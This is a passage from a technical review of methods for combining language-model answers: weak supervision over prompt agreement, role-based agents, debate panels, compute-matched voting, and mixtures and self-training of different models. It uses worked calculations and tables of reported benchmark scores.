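Weak supervision makes these estimates from how often the prompts agree. A simplified case with three prompts, yes-or-no answers and independent errors shows how this is possible. Let $p_i$ be the accuracy of prompt $i$, and let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. Two prompts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

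$$p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j) = \frac{1 + a_i a_j}{2}$$

Suppose prompts 1 and 2 agree on 66% of inputs, prompts 1 and 3 on 58%, and prompts 2 and 3 on 54%. Then $a_1a_2 = 0.32$, $a_1a_3 = 0.16$ and $a_2a_3 = 0.08$, so

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08}} = 0.8$$

Prompt 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, assuming it is better than guessing. The same calculation gives 70% for prompt 2 and 60% for prompt 3. A majority vote among the three would be right only 83.4% of the time, so the best way to combine them here is to follow prompt 1 alone.

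This calculation would overrate prompts that share mistakes, because they agree more often than prompts with independent errors. On two tasks, Arora and colleagues found that prompts' errors overlapped 69% more than independent errors would. AMA therefore also estimates which prompts depend on one another. Its weighted combination beat a majority vote by up to 8.7 points.

With AMA, GPT-J matched or beat few-shot GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 15 of 20 benchmarks. Much of the improvement came from asking open questions, before any votes were combined. On CommitmentBank, which tests whether a statement follows from a text, GPT-J scored 22.0% with eight examples in the original true-or-false format and 83.3% with questions. Recent models follow instructions much better than GPT-J, so they would probably gain less from a change of format.

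Weak supervision needs a batch of inputs but not their answers. People still write the examples that show how to form and answer questions, though the same examples can serve many tasks. Arora and colleagues also used labelled tasks to find which format worked. If every prompt makes the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

### Separate examples for each role

Giving models different roles can require more annotation. In *CoMM*, Chen, Han and Zhang (2024) had three instances of GPT-3.5 work together on college physics problems. One answered as a physicist. A second read that answer and gave its own as a mathematician, and a third summarised the discussion and chose the final answer.

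In the few-shot version, both experts' prompts contained the same five solved problems, but with reasoning written for each expert's role, so the five problems needed ten rationales. At one minute per label and five per rationale, as assumed earlier, this takes 55 minutes, compared with 30 for one rationale per problem.

| Physics prompt | Zero-shot (%) | Few-shot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | 50.0 | 56.9 |
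| One mathematician | 42.2 | 58.8 |
| Two mathematicians | 52.9 | 59.8 |
| Physicist and mathematician | 54.9 | 64.7 |

The test has only 102 questions, so the mixed team's five-question lead over two mathematicians could be due to chance. On Moral Scenarios, a larger set of questions about right and wrong, CoMM beat ordinary few-shot chain of thought by 0.1 points, or one question. A second round of discussion lowered the few-shot physics score to 55.9%.

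Chen and colleagues also gave all of CoMM's prompt text to one instance, which played every role in a single response. It scored 56.9% on physics and 42.7% on Moral Scenarios. The separate instances scored 65.0% on Moral Scenarios, but they also made more calls to the model. The experiments don't include a vote among several ordinary answers, which would have used a similar amount of computation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people have to design the roles and examples for each task.

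### Debate on shared evidence

In a debate, models read one another's arguments and can change their answers. *More Debate, Same Evidence* tests this with three instances of GPT-5.5 Chat that judge whether a text supports a claim. One acts as a sceptic, one as an advocate for the claim and one as an expert in the subject. Each answers separately, reads the others' arguments and answers again. A fixed set of rules then combines their verdicts.

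Across six datasets, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points below that of a single GPT-5 mini to 8.5 points above it. Since the panel used a different model, the debate itself may not explain the gains. On the dataset where the panel beat GPT-5 mini by 8.5 points, it scored 1.3 points below a reasoning model.

Arguments in the second round mostly resembled those in the first, as one might expect from instances that have the same training and read the same text. The advocate and the expert also tended to make errors together, with correlations of 0.67 to 0.93. The sceptic was more independent on some datasets, but any two instances that agreed could outvote it.

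An optimiser similar to GEPA then rewrote the three roles' prompts, producing seven alternatives to the original set. The best alternative raised accuracy on 120 new items from 53.3% to 59.2%. The panel got the other 49 items wrong under every set of prompts, so no vote among the alternatives could have beaten the best one. The original panel had declined to give a verdict on all seven of the items gained.

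The 24-item development set couldn't distinguish this winner from an alternative that scored 8.3 points lower on the new items. The alternative also scored below the original prompts on those items. Agreement within the panel couldn't replace more labels, because its members made many of the same mistakes.

### More discussion or more answers

A debate should be compared with a single model that gets the same amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, works out how many separate answers from one model would use as many tokens as a debate. Suppose $K$ models debate for $T$ rounds, and from the second round each one reads the others' latest answers. If the answer makes up a share $r$ of the tokens in an ordinary call, the debate costs as much as

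$$KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

separate answers. With five models, two rounds, and prompts and answers of equal length, this is $10 + 20 \times 0.5 = 20$. A vote among 20 answers would therefore be a fair comparison.

A vote can be more accurate than a debate that uses much more computation. In a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, accuracy across 14 pairings of models and benchmarks averaged 67.0% for single answers, 71.5% for debates among five agents and 74.7% for votes among five answers. The agents gave those five answers before the debate began, so stopping there and counting votes would have saved computation and improved average accuracy.

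*PACE* also covers eight other studies. On average, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points below repeated sampling or another baseline with a matched budget. Multi-agent systems had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they showed no gain over repeated sampling. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also reports that one agent matched or beat groups of agents on questions that require several facts when both had the same number of reasoning tokens.

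Discussion can lower accuracy because models abandon right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose each round corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. A group that starts at 80% gains 4 points and loses 8, leaving it at 76%. In general, if a round corrects a share $c$ of wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of right ones, average accuracy falls whenever it starts above

$$\frac{c}{c+s}$$

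which is two thirds in this example. The calculation assumes that these shares don't depend on how many of the other models are right, which is unlikely to be exactly true, but it shows why a debate that helps weak models can harm strong ones.

Discussion is more useful when each model has evidence that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by dividing the clues to a four-choice question among instances of an open model. Debate scored higher than a vote that used less computation, but still below random guessing, so having the necessary clues within the group was not enough. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, all the instances had the same information, and debate scored 1.5 points below voting with the same number of tokens. Neither method needs labels, so debate saves no annotation to make up for its lower accuracy.

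### Combining different models

Groups of different models have done better, especially when labelled data guides how they work together. In *MoCo*, Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared 26 ways of combining models, testing most of them on two groups of three models. The methods beat the best single model in 61.0% of settings. The table shows results, in per cent, for a group of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

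| Method | Use of labelled development examples | General questions | Maths | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | Needed to identify it | 50.4 | 83.4 | 41.3 |
| Majority vote | None | 52.8 | 65.8 | 41.1 |
| Prompt routing | None | 57.9 | 83.7 | 46.1 |
| Trained router | Train a model to assign questions | 49.0 | 81.5 | 32.0 |
| LLM Blender | Optionally train models to rank and merge answers | 63.5 | 86.7 | 53.0 |
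| AggLM | Train a model to merge answers | 69.2 | 89.2 | 52.4 |

In prompt routing, a model reads a short description of each member of the group and sends the question to the most suitable one. This needs no labelled answers and little more computation than a single response, so it is the clearest case here of saving both labels and computation. But the gain was much smaller for the other group, three versions of one model fine-tuned on different data. Its average score across all tasks rose only from 54.9% to 55.8%.

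The two methods that merge answers gained more, but they can use large development sets of 200 labelled problems for GSM8K and 1,000 questions for MMLU-redux. The comparison doesn't include a single model fine-tuned on the same labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from combining models and how much from the labelled examples. Most of the methods also use more computation than the single model, which answers only once.

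Feng and colleagues kept the group size at eight but varied the number of different models, using eight copies of one model, four copies each of two, two copies each of four, or eight different models. Performance rose with the number of different models, so the gain didn't come just from running more models. But the groups with more different models may also have included a stronger one, which would help even if the models' errors overlapped.

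They also report that groups solved an average of 18.5% of the problems that none of their members could solve alone. This could mean that models supply missing pieces of one another's solutions. But the models' answers were randomly sampled, so a model that fails once may succeed on another attempt. Giving each model several attempts alone would show how many of these problems required a group.

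### Training models on the group's answers

Running several models for every query takes a lot of compute, so another approach uses the group to train its members. Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026), in *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, had models answer questions together and then fine-tuned each one on the group's answers. The improved models formed a new group, and the process ran for three rounds. Across 15 datasets, individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the groups by 14.9%. After training, users can run one of the models alone.

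The best single model also improved, though by less than the overall averages did. In a group of three general-purpose models that debated their answers, the top score rose from 81.7% to 84.3% on MATH and from 32.8% to 35.0% on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. On GPQA Diamond, it rose by two questions out of 99.

On MATH, the group had started at 74.6%, well below its best member, so that member improved after training on answers that were less accurate overall than its own. Some of the answers may have corrected its mistakes, or more training on similar questions may have helped regardless of which model wrote the answers. Training the same model on its own answers, with equal computation, would help separate these explanations.

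The models learned from one another's answers, so the training text needed no human-written solutions. But the process still used labels. The debate used a held-out set to choose which model would write the final answer, and a version with a trained router learned from scores which model answered each question best. Every version used a development set, with about 1,000 questions on the larger datasets, to choose which round's models to keep.
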